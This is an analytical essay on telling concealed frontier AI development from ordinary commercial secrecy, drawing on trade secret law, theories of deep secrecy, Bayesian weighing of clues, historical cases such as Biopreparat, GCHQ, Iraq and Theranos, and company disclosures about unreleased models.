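# How to tell concealed frontier AI development from ordinary commercial secrecy

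## What counts as concealment and how clues are weighed

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and they keep much about them private, including how they train them, which ones they have not released, and what their own tests found. Governments that buy, fund or inspect these systems also keep information private. Most of this secrecy has ordinary reasons. A company that publishes its methods gives them to its competitors, and some technical details would help thieves or hostile states. Ordinary confidentiality means withholding information for a recognised reason of this kind, without deceiving anyone or breaking a duty to disclose. Concealment, which is narrower and worse, means hiding a material fact (one that could change somebody's decision) from a person or body entitled to it, either by breaking a duty to disclose or by creating a false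 impression. Because both consist largely of silence, an outsider who learns only that a laboratory has secrets can infer almost nothing about whether it is concealing something or keeping ordinary confidences.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train a model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusts the numbers until the outputs improve. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far, so a model can leave the frontier without changing, once others surpass it. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a company's stock of them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the performance of a single H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced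 in 2022. A building with 50,000 chips, each twice as fast as an H100, holds 100,000 H100e.

An unreleased model is one that its developer has trained but not offered to the public. The developer may still deploy it internally, which means using it for the developer's own work. A model can be internally deployed whether or not outsiders can use it too. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the term more strictly, for systems available only to the organisation that developed them. They expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside companies, where the systems can speed up the companies' own research, and they think firms may cut back on public release to protect a lead. Very little is publicly known about internal deployments, according to the International AI Safety Report, an expert review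 that they quote. An unreleased model in daily use at a laboratory is therefore to be expected and is not by itself a scandal.

### Trade secrets and classified information

Two bodies of American law recognise reasons for withholding information. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave companies a way to sue in federal court over stolen secrets. Under the definition in the U.S. Code, nearly any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined* splits the second condition in two, so that jurors check separately that the information is secret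 and that its value comes from being secret.

A method for training a model more cheaply easily fits this definition. But neither condition concerns danger or what a regulator ought to know. As written, the definition might also cover a test result showing that a model could help someone build a weapon, provided the company guards the result and rivals would pay to see it. The 2016 Act also narrowed the group that must not know the information, from "the public" to other people who can get economic value from it, who in practice are mostly competitors.

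The condition about reasonable measures makes concealment harder to spot, because honest owners need locked rooms, non-disclosure agreements and short access lists to keep legal protection, and these look suspicious from outside. The same part of the Code does not count reverse engineering or independent derivation as improper means, so someone who works out a company's secret from lawful public traces has not stolen it.

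Classified information belongs to governments. In the United States, *Classified National Security Information* (Executive Order 13526; Obama, 2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with the authority to classify must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the government, or produced by or for it. It must fall in a listed category, one of which covers scientific and technological matters relating to national security. And the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do. The expected harm must amount to "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), by ISOO, the government's classification overseer, still treats the order as the source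 of the rules.

A company working on its own account therefore cannot classify anything, though it may hold classified information once it does work for the government. The order also forbids officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, but it is harder to check whether they comply. People who already have authorised access may challenge a classification. Members of the public may ask for a review of specific information, but only if they already suspect or know that it exists.

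### Deep and shallow secrets

That last difficulty is known as deep secrecy. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished deep secrets from shallow ones in disputes between private parties, and *Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), applied the distinction to governments. Outsiders know that a shallow secret exists but not what it contains, whereas they don't suspect that a deep secret exists. For example, if an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but not what anyone said there, the secret is shallow, and she can ask about it or complain. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, the secret is deep, and vigilance won't help her.

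Pozen measures a secret's depth on a scale, by how many people know it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. He thinks a two-way split is too crude for anything as large as a state, where some officials know a secret, others could find out and most people are unaware of it. The sort of person can matter more than the number. In his running example, the CIA plots to kill a foreign prime minister, and only its own leaders and a few White House officials know. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers would barely change the number, but their job is to enforce the law, and they may well get the plot called off. At an AI company, a board member or an outside safety tester could play a similar part. Timing can also outweigh the other factors. If the public hears of the plot the day after the killing, Pozen still counts it as a deep secret, because nobody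 outside had a chance to influence it.

He also raised what he called the problem of specification, which may be the article's most useful point for AI: how deep a secret is depends on how it is described. Americans at war assumed that their government was developing weapons and keeping the details quiet, but hardly any of them could have anticipated a nuclear one. The atomic bomb project was therefore a shallow secret when described as "a weapons programme" and a deep one when described as "a nuclear weapons programme". Similarly, it is barely a secret that a laboratory has a better model than the one it sells, but the fact that the model has a particular capability may be a very deep one. Anyone who alleges a hidden project should state which fact outsiders failed to suspect, because the seriousness of the charge depends on it.

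A secret's depth is a reason to look harder, but not much more. Pozen expects illegal programmes to be deeper secrets than legal ones, other things being equal, and programmes with cover stories to be deeper than those without. But Pozen also gives an example of a defensible deep secret, in which a health agency finds a new virus and says nothing for a while because it does not yet know whether the virus is dangerous and fears a panic. Shallow secrets can also cover illegal government conduct, a problem that the law professor Condon has written about and thinks scholars have neglected. Depth is also different from how closely a secret is guarded. Everybody knows that AI companies protect the numbers that make up their models, so those secrets are shallow even though they are heavily guarded.

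### When secrecy turns into deception

The philosopher Sissela Bok examined the ethics of secrecy in her book *Secrets* (1982). According to Lee's *Bok*, a web page of extracts, she defined keeping a secret from someone as intentionally blocking information, or evidence of it, from reaching that person. Time's *The Public Life of Secrecy*, an essay on the book, quotes her as writing, "While all deception requires secrecy, all secrecy is not meant to deceive." Bok, who had written an earlier book on lying, presumed every lie to be wrong until someone justified it, but she made no such presumption about secrets.

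Bok defended some control over secrecy on four grounds, which Lee also quotes: it protects what we are, what we intend, what we do and what we own. The last three apply reasonably well to a company, which has plans to finish before rivals react, negotiations under way, and methods it paid to develop. The first does not, because it rests on Bok's view that human beings with no control over secrecy could not stay sane or free, and a corporation has no mental health to protect. To that extent, a company's claim to secrecy is weaker than a person's. Bok seems to have leaned this way too. According to Kirkus Reviews (1982), she offered no single criterion for judging secrets but tended to mistrust secrecy in the public sphere, while accepting that the public's "right to know" has limits.

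Mahon disputes her starting point in *Secrets vs. Lies*, arguing that keeping a secret, like lying, needs a moral justification, though possibly a very weak one, so that secrets and lies differ in degree and not in kind. If Mahon is right, an AI company needs at least some justification for everything it keeps secret, though the risk that competitors would copy it would presumably be enough in most cases.

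Bok and Mahon agree that keeping quiet, deceiving and lying are separate acts. Mahon places them in that order on a scale that starts from complete candour. Deception without lying deserves particular attention because careful organisations end up doing it. For example, a company might use a powerful new model internally every day, while its spokesman, asked whether such a model exists, replies that the company has no plans to release one this year. This is a half-truth, a statement that is literally true but creates a false belief because of what it leaves out. Mahon cites the philosopher Jennifer Saul, who holds that misleading people with the truth is morally equivalent to lying to them. One need not accept that view to count half-truths as a way of creating a false impression, and securities law has its own rules about them.

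### Four questions

Put together, these distinctions give a test that an outsider can apply to a particular case.

1. Do outsiders know that the work exists and lack only the details, or do they not know of it at all?
2. Who lacks the information: rivals, or overseers and the public?
3. Has the keeper simply stayed silent, or made false or half-true statements?
4. Does the keeper have a duty to disclose?

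Of the four factors, whether the work's existence is secret affects how hard the work is to find and whether people who don't know about it can protect themselves, but it never decides alone whether the secrecy counts as concealment. That depends on the other three. Someone must be entitled to the fact, and whoever keeps it secret must have either misled them or broken a duty to tell them.

When the law requires disclosure, staying silent becomes a violation. Pozen makes this point about reports that American law requires the executive branch to send to Congress. An official can still ignore the requirement, and Congress may never find out, but the official has then broken the law, whereas without the requirement the official would only have been reticent. The same silence from two laboratories can therefore be innocent in one country and a violation in another.

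Planting a false hint about a company's own methods to waste a competitor's time fits neither definition. It is not ordinary confidentiality, because the company has deceived someone, but it is not concealment either, because the competitor had no right to the truth. In practice few cases are like this, because a public statement rarely reaches only rivals. If investors or regulators are entitled to the facts and rely on the same false hint, the company has misled them too.

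Three invented cases show the test at work.

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train models with half the usual compute and does not publish it. Outsiders know that the laboratory does this kind of research, but they don't know the details. The laboratory wants to keep the method from rivals. It has said nothing false, and no rule requires it to publish. This is ordinary confidentiality, and the method is very likely a trade secret as well.

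A second laboratory has trained a model much stronger than its public one and has used it internally for five months without announcing it. Rivals, customers, the public and the government all lack this information. As with the bomb, whether outsiders "know that the work exists" depends on how the work is described, because they assume there is some unreleased model but have no idea how strong it is. If the laboratory has kept quiet and no reporting rule applies, this is still ordinary confidentiality, even if it makes people uncomfortable. It becomes concealment if the chief executive tells a legislative committee that the public model is the best the company has.

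In the last case, a regulator with the legal power to ask sends a written question about whether the company has trained any model above a certain amount of compute. The company has, but answers no. This is concealment on any reading, because the company had a duty to answer and made a false statement to its overseer. If a company instead openly refuses to answer, arguing that the regulator lacks the power to ask, the regulator knows that the company is withholding an answer and can go to court. If the court finds that the duty applied all along, the refusal was also concealment, but of a shallow secret, one the regulator knew existed, which is much easier to remedy.

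### The objection from missing duties

The second case points to the main weakness of the test, which is that its result depends on which duties exist, and lawmakers may be slow to create them. Suppose the laboratory knows that its unannounced model is dangerous, but no statute yet requires anyone to report this, and the laboratory makes no false statement. If duties come only from statutes, its silence counts as ordinary confidentiality, just as it would for a cheaper training method. Meanwhile, a company that breaks a reporting rule over a minor fact counts as concealing. The test would then treat a minor reporting breach more severely than silence about a potential catastrophe, which seems wrong.

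The reply is to ask about legal and moral duties separately and report both answers. The laboratory with the dangerous model has then acted lawfully but, on most views of what people owe to those they put at risk, is guilty of moral concealment. Earlier writing on secrecy also separates the two. Scheppele regarded deep secrets as presumptively unjust and wanted the law to reflect that, and Pozen writes of a government's "moral or legal duties" to disclose, treating them as duties that can differ.

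A drawback of this reply is that people argue about moral duties, whereas they can look up legal ones, and an accuser can always find a duty that fits the accusation. Lawyers have trouble with this even in the narrower field of trade secrets. Buccafusco et al. (2025), in a Notre Dame Law Review article on separating harmful trade secrets from socially beneficial ones, see piecemeal limits fitted to particular contexts as the most viable path for the foreseeable future. A charge that concealment breached a moral duty deserves more weight when the accuser names the duty, the people the company owed it to, and the decision those people would have made differently.

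### How much a clue should move an estimate

The test works on facts, and outsiders usually have only clues. A clue is worth something only in so far as it turns up more often under concealment than under ordinary confidentiality. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is the probability of the clue if there is concealment, divided by its probability if there is only ordinary confidentiality. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form when one works in odds:

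odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

A clue that nearly always accompanies concealment is still nearly useless if it is almost as common without concealment. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a given laboratory has a 5% probability of concealing something important, which is odds of 1 to 19, and it then stops publishing its research. If 90% of concealing laboratories would do that, and 80% of laboratories protecting only trade secrets, the likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125, and the probability rises from 5% to about 5.6%. In a group of 2,000 laboratories, 100 would be concealing something important and 1,900 would not. Of these, 90 concealing laboratories and 1,520 others would stop publishing, and 90 out of 1,610 is 5.6%.

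Suppose instead that a company's official filing contradicts its public statement, and that this happens with 30% of concealing laboratories and 1% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 30. Among the same 2,000 laboratories, 30 concealing ones and 19 others would show such a contradiction, so the estimate rises to 30 out of 49, or about 61%. Most concealing laboratories would never show this clue, so its absence lowers the estimate only from 5% to about 3.6%.

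The estimate depends mainly on the 1%, the share of innocent laboratories whose filings and statements contradict each other. This can happen because the documents date from different months, or because a press officer and a lawyer mean different things by "model". If the share is 5% rather than 1%, the estimate after the contradiction is 24%, not 61%. When a document looks damning, it is therefore more useful to find out how often honest companies produce similar ones than to focus on how well it fits a story of guilt, as people tend to do.

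We can multiply the likelihood ratios of several clues only if the clues are independent, meaning that once we assume there is concealment, or assume there is not, seeing one clue does not make the next more likely. Clues from a single source are far from independent. Suppose a newspaper reports, citing an anonymous employee, that a laboratory is hiding a model. If such a report has a likelihood ratio of 4, it raises the estimated probability of concealment from 5% to about 17%. Two more newspapers then run the story. Multiplying 4 by 4 by 4 gives 64, which would raise the estimate from 5% to 77%. But if all three reporters spoke to the same employee, the later stories were about as likely to appear whether the employee was right or wrong. Their likelihood ratio, given the first story, is close to 1, so the estimate should stay near 17%.

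A shared cause can be harder to spot than a shared informant. If a laboratory stops publishing, takes down a page about its research staff and makes employees sign stricter agreements, all in one month, and one new security policy explains all three changes, they amount to roughly one weak clue. Pozen describes how intelligence analysts assemble a mosaic by combining pieces of information that are harmless individually but revealing together. The method is sound, but the pieces have to be independent of each other.

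The estimate also depends on the starting figure of 5%. If that figure had been 1%, the contradictory filing would have raised the estimate to 23%, and if it had been 20%, to 88%. Nobody has measured the true rate. Pozen explains that researchers can study a government's deep secret only after it has come out, and cannot know how it compares with those still hidden. The same problem applies to AI companies. A rate based on past cases counts only the concealment that was eventually exposed, and some suspicions dismissed as false alarms may have been correct.

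## Past cases of suspected concealment and how they turned out

Evidence from defectors, declassified papers, a criminal trial and an invasion has settled some older suspicions about secret work. In two of the five cases below, outsiders correctly suspected a weapons programme. In the third, a British agency kept a mathematical discovery secret for 27 years. Iraq before 2003 was a false alarm, and Theranos, an American blood-testing company, used trade secrecy to hide that its technology did not work as promised.

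### The missing fission papers

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split, or fission, when neutrons hit them. Physicists soon saw that a chain of such fissions might power a bomb, but at first they still published freely. Nearly a hundred papers on fission had appeared by the end of 1939. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet nuclear physicist who had joined the armed forces, later noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new work on fission and inferred that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one, as the physicist Rudolf Peierls recounted in The New York Review of Books.

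Flyorov was right about the project, but it was not why the papers had stopped. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, traced the silence to the physicists themselves. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who feared a German bomb, tried to organise a publication ban in 1939 but failed when a French team decided to publish. In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists, who held back the sensitive ones without government involvement. President Roosevelt approved exploring a bomb only in October 1941, according to the historian David Holloway in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Anyone who inferred from the missing papers at Christmas 1940 that the project existed would have been most of a year too early.

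The same clue also pointed to Germany, which had no serious bomb project. Shamberg (2001) writes in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that Flyorov saw the gap in British and German journals too, and concluded that all three countries were developing nuclear weapons. Britain had decided to build a bomb in the late summer of 1941. Holloway explains that Germany essentially decided not to, and that its whole effort probably involved about 1,000 people. In 1945, Flyorov joined a Soviet mission to Germany that found the work had not got far.

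The fourth country is Flyorov's own, the Soviet Union. Soviet fission research mostly stopped when Germany invaded in June 1941, because the physicists left for war work. Two of them had just calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material, but their paper went unpublished because of the war. A foreign reader who noticed the missing Soviet papers in early 1942 and reasoned as Flyorov did would have wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union already had a bomb project. So of the four countries whose fission papers had vanished, two had decided to pursue a bomb by the time Flyorov wrote. The missing papers were reasonable evidence of a bomb project, but much weaker evidence than accounts of the story usually suggest.

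In another version of the story, the Soviets were struck that no American responded to Flyorov's 1940 discovery that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, points out that Stalin's pact with Hitler gave Americans another reason not to reply.

Leonid Kvasnikov, a Soviet intelligence officer, probably made the best use of the clue. He noticed the same gap and, as Shamberg describes, asked agents abroad to find out which research centres were working on uranium. He treated the silence as a reason to look for other evidence, which spies could gather whether or not a laboratory's staff published. By October 1941 Moscow had much better evidence than missing papers: a British government report concluding that a bomb was feasible. But Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, found the material from his British agents suspiciously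 good and feared a trap. Flyorov's letter also had little effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* leaves open whether Stalin ever saw it.

Keeping the atomic bomb secret from Moscow was ordinary confidentiality under the test in the previous section, because the Soviet government had no recognised claim to American weapons research. Most members of Congress had a better claim because they were voting on the project's funding, but they did not know what the money was for.

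### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union concealed a biological weapons programme that it had an explicit duty not to run. In April 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce, test or transfer biological weapons. For more than twenty years this was the only treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction (University of Maryland presentation, 2013). Soviet leaders had already decided to expand their programme when they signed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates that decision to about November 1969, when President Nixon ended the American programme.

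The cover was Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly did civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology research. It partly fooled even people inside. The Guardian's (2001) obituary of the microbiologist Vladimir Pasechnik reports that the defence ministry offered him his own laboratory in 1974, with an unlimited budget and 400 good scientists. The laboratory nominally worked on vaccines and crop protection, and he did not realise that it belonged to a weapons network until it was running. Since even the director had at first missed the laboratory's purpose, outsiders had little chance of working it out from photographs of the buildings.

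The main outside clue came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax killed more than sixty people in the city of Sverdlovsk. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. American intelligence blamed weapons research. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, a reasonable explanation because people do catch anthrax from infected livestock. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA consulted, thought it plausible for years.

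Better data would have shown early on which of the two explanations was right. Bad meat should make people ill wherever they bought it, whereas a leak should make them ill downwind. Western analysts suspected a leak in 1979 but could not go to Sverdlovsk to map the cases. When Meselson and his colleagues did so in the 1990s, they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military site, and that livestock had died further along the same line.

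Instead, the question was settled when Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989, about fifteen years after Biopreparat began. Analysts had been right that a programme existed, but he revealed that it was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even insiders' figures for its size don't agree well. One estimate cited by the Federation is more than 40,000 workers at 47 or more sites, including 9,000 scientists and perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens.

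Soviet leaders kept up the deception after Pasechnik left. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) reports that internal papers show them debating the cover-up while they rejected American and British protests. Russia's president later admitted that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had a military cause. A second defector, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992, after seventeen years in the programme. The Soviet Union had by then dissolved. In *Biohazard*, Alibek says his debriefings gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme.

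In the late 1960s the American government ran a deception campaign to suggest that it had a secret biological weapons programme, when it had none. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They think the campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped their biological weapons work, and so helped drive the Soviet programme. Signs of a secret programme can therefore be planted, and the people they mislead may respond by building the same thing themselves.

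### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and armies and governments spent heavily on distributing keys safely. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in an internal paper that sharing a key in advance was unnecessary in principle. In the scheme now called public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to lock a message and keeps secret a second key that unlocks it.

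Ellis had no practical way to do this. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in 1973, using the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is very hard. A colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out a related method for agreeing on a key in 1974. Researchers in the United States then found both methods independently and published them in 1976 and 1977, and their versions later secured much of the internet's commerce. GCHQ did not disclose its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

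Outsiders had little to notice, because the discovery needed only a few people and some paper, and GCHQ seems to have made little use of it at the time. The one real clue was gossip. Whitfield Diffie, one of the Americans, heard that Ellis had made the discovery first and visited him in 1982. According to Steven Levy in *Wired* (1999), Ellis would say only that Diffie's side had done a lot more with it. Such a hint could easily be an empty boast, because after somebody publishes a breakthrough, insiders at a secret agency can suggest that they had it years earlier and nobody can check.

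It was public knowledge that GCHQ did secret work on codes, so at that general level the secret was shallow. This particular discovery was a deep secret, at least until the rumours began. It was probably not concealment, because GCHQ is not known to have lied about it and it is hard to name anyone outside government whom it owed the information. The case matters here because the secret lasted 27 years and ended only when the agency chose to reveal it.

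### Iraq before 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to declare and give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq hid an offensive biological programme from inspectors until 1995, so by 2002 analysts had good reason to start by assuming that concealment was likely.

Later evidence also seemed to point to concealment. Iraqi officials obstructed inspectors and kept them out of certain sites, and Iraq's records did not fully account for its weapons. Iraq had declared making about 8,500 litres of anthrax and said it had destroyed all of it in 1991, but Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, told the Security Council in January 2003 that he had no convincing evidence of the destruction. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 had already concluded that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

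American and allied forces invaded in March 2003, and the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of weapons experts, searched sites and documents and questioned the officials responsible. Its main report, in September 2004, found no stockpiles apart from some munitions from before 1991. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and destroyed most of its forbidden weapons that year, but it did so secretly and without keeping proper records, so it could not later prove that the weapons were gone. Although Saddam Hussein wanted sanctions lifted, he was evasive because he also wanted Iran to go on believing that he might have such weapons, and because he was afraid of inspectors learning how to find him.

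The American commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction reported in March 2005 that the intelligence community had been "dead wrong in almost all of its pre-war judgments" about Iraq's weapons. It found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by looking for evidence that Iraq did not have weapons, and that they took signs of innocence as further proof of how well Iraq hid things. If analysts count both finding a weapon and failing to find one as evidence of a programme, a search can't help them tell whether the programme exists.

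Two of the commission's details have obvious parallels elsewhere. In 2002, analysts saw more suspicious lorry movements at munitions depots and took this as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. But the United States had started photographing those depots more often, so some or all of the apparent increase may have come from the extra pictures. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested heavily on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account and whom American intelligence officers had not been able to question.

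Iraq's efforts to comply with the UN's demands were also mistaken for concealment. American forces intercepted one Iraqi officer telling another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, and the Secretary of State played the recording to the Security Council as proof of concealment. *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), a study of captured Iraqi records by Woods, Lacey and Murray, concluded that the regime was trying to make sure it complied. The best human source was Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes. He defected to Jordan in 1995 and told inspectors there that Iraq had destroyed its weapons. Governments emphasised what he revealed about past programmes far more than his statement that the weapons were gone.

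The Survey Group found small undeclared laboratories that Iraq's intelligence service had used to study poisons. If any concealment counted as a success, the clues would appear to have been right about Iraq. They should be judged against the charge made in 2003, which was that Iraq had stockpiles and active weapons programmes.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that it could run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. From 2013 it sold tests to the public in Walgreens pharmacies. The company would not explain how its device worked, saying that large laboratory companies would copy it, which is a common reason for commercial secrecy.

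As in Flyorov's case, one clue was a lack of published research. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine, pointed out in *JAMA* in February 2015 that Theranos had attracted enormous attention with almost no peer-reviewed research. He was right to worry, but the clue was weak. Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis (2019) later found that most healthcare start-ups valued at more than a billion dollars had contributed little or nothing to the published literature, so an investor who avoided every company that did not publish would have avoided most of Theranos's honest peers as well.

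Former Theranos employees supplied the stronger evidence. In October 2015 John Carreyrou reported in *The Wall Street Journal*, largely from their accounts, that the company used its own device for only a small fraction of its tests and ran most of the others on machines bought from established manufacturers. Laboratory staff had also complained to regulators. Federal inspectors found serious faults, Theranos withdrew or corrected large numbers of results, and in January 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

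At her trial, Holmes testified that Theranos had not told its partners about the machines it bought because its engineers had altered them and the alterations were trade secrets. That may have been true, since the legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to cover clever changes to a commercial analyser. But the right to keep the alterations from rivals did not entitle Theranos to tell investors that its own device ran the tests. The secrecy hid a missing capability, and for two years outsiders wrongly assumed that such heavily guarded technology must be valuable.

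### Comparing the clues

| Case | Cover or stated reason | Main clue | Innocent explanation of that clue | Time until outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | None given | Fission papers stopped | Physicists on other war work, or censoring themselves as a precaution | About 2 years to Flyorov's letter, 5 to the public |
| Biopreparat | Civilian pharmaceutical research | Anthrax outbreak near a military site | Tainted meat | About 15 years |
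| GCHQ | Classified work | Rumours among cryptographers | Boasting after the fact | 27 years |
| Iraq | Claimed to have no weapons left | Evasion and missing records | Bluffing Iran, leaders' security, poor record-keeping | False alarm, settled 18 months after the invasion |
| Theranos | Trade secrets | No published research | Normal for a start-up | About 2 years after public sales began |

Silence and evasiveness appear in all five cases, so they are a poor way to tell the true alarms from the false one. People with direct knowledge were a much better guide. They exposed Biopreparat and Theranos, and Kamel was right about Iraq's weapons. But Curveball also claimed inside knowledge, and no one could independently confirm his account. In contrast, Pasechnik and Alibek described Biopreparat from different positions within it, and several Theranos employees gave compatible accounts that inspectors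 could check against the laboratory's equipment.

Physical evidence was useful when it would have looked different under the two explanations, as with the map of anthrax victims. The lorry traffic around the depots in Iraq was not useful, because it would have occurred in either case.

### The secrets missing from the list

These five cases cannot show how often secret projects are detected, because only exposed projects can be on the list. The list would look the same whether outsiders eventually exposed four secret projects in five or four in four hundred, and adding another fifty famous cases would not help. The times in the table have the same problem, because the longest-kept secrets are still missing from it.

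The GCHQ case comes closest to showing what the cases that never came to light might look like. No outsider proved it, and if the agency had decided in 1997 to wait another thirty years, it would now be only a rumour about a dead engineer. The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, also nearly stayed hidden. The Soviet Union did not announce it until President Truman had, and Holloway writes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that it might have remained secret if the Americans had not got a long-range detection system ready in time. Other programmes have been only partly exposed. The Soviet agriculture ministry ran a separate programme, Ekology, against crops and livestock, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes its work as still hidden from outsiders.

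False alarms are also missing from the record, but for a different reason. Most suspicions fade, and nobody learns whether they were right. We know that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction because an army occupied the country and more than a thousand people searched it. Hardly any other suspicion is tested that thoroughly.

Past cases can help estimate the likelihood ratio of a particular clue, and for that the ordinary cases matter as much as the famous ones. Outsiders learned more about the value of Ioannidis's clue from the study of healthcare start-ups than they would have from another scandal.

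### How far this carries over to AI

AI development differs from most of these cases in ways that ought to help outsiders. Training a frontier model takes large data centres, which need land, power and chips, whereas Cocks made his discovery by thinking for an evening. Staff can move between AI companies without defecting to a foreign country, and they take with them at least the knowledge of what their old company has built. Paying customers can also test an AI product against the company's claims, much as doctors could send a patient's blood to a second laboratory.

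The old cases show that each advantage has a limit. Biopreparat had dozens of sites and tens of thousands of workers, and outsiders could see the buildings but had difficulty knowing what went on inside. A data centre that trains a secret model may look the same as one that serves customers. Employees who leave may know only their own part of the work, as Pasechnik did at first. Customers can test only what the company sells them, so they are better placed to expose a faulty product like Theranos's blood tests than an unreleased model used internally.

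In other respects, concealment is no easier to detect in AI. A better training method can be a short idea known to a few people, more like Cocks's discovery than a weapons plant, and it can run in a data centre that everyone already knows about. AI companies have published less in recent years, but competition alone is a good enough explanation that Flyorov's inference from missing papers is weaker for them than it was for American physics. An AI company may also gain from seeming to have more than it does. Saddam Hussein thought he gained from this, and Theranos did gain from it for years. A company that hints at an extraordinary model it won't show outsiders may therefore have no such model.

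## What company statements and incidents reveal about unreleased models

OpenAI and Anthropic say openly that they have better models than the ones they sell, and they have published results from them. The gap between internal and public models is therefore a shallow secret, meaning that outsiders know it exists but mostly don't know how large it is or what the unreleased models are doing.

### Models announced before release

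In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious contest for school-age mathematicians. It did not plan to release the model for months. In early August it launched GPT-5 but kept back the olympiad model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes this as normal, because all the major models spend months inside the company before release.

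In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a selected group of users, so the public knew about a model it could not try. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. In November a research version of Anthropic's Claude model helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

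A company's announcement that an unreleased model has proved a theorem is unusually good evidence, because anyone with the training can check the proof without access to the model. Theranos, by contrast, asked people to trust a device they could not examine. The proof gives a lower bound on the company's capabilities, but it is weaker evidence of how much human help the model had, how much compute the company spent, or how often the model failed on similar problems.

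Announcement and launch dates are of limited help in judging concealment. A company chooses when to announce a model and when to start selling it, so outsiders cannot tell from either date when its staff started using the model.

### How far ahead the internal models are

Nobody outside the companies has measured the gap directly, and the published estimates use different methods.

AI Frontiers counts only calendar time and gives a figure of "months". That figure includes safety testing and refinement, which would take time even at a company that wasn't trying to withhold anything.

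gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reasons from training schedules. Outside estimates put a company's largest training runs at three to four months. From public remarks and the labels on an OpenAI chart, gw guesses that five or six months separated two OpenAI models, one code-named Spud, from about March 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, a company that always kept one finished generation in reserve would be about half a year ahead of its own products. gw also guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal sibling of it, produced one of the year's best-known mathematical results. It was on sale by 18 November. If the October manuscripts came from the same model, the public waited about six weeks between seeing the results and being able to buy the model, on top of however long OpenAI had been using it before October.

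A third approach converts a difference in test scores into time. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, published a graph of capability scores for Anthropic's models, some of them unnamed. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) points out that two of the unnamed models share dates with public ones, and takes each pair to be versions of the same trained model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the trend of 29 points a year.

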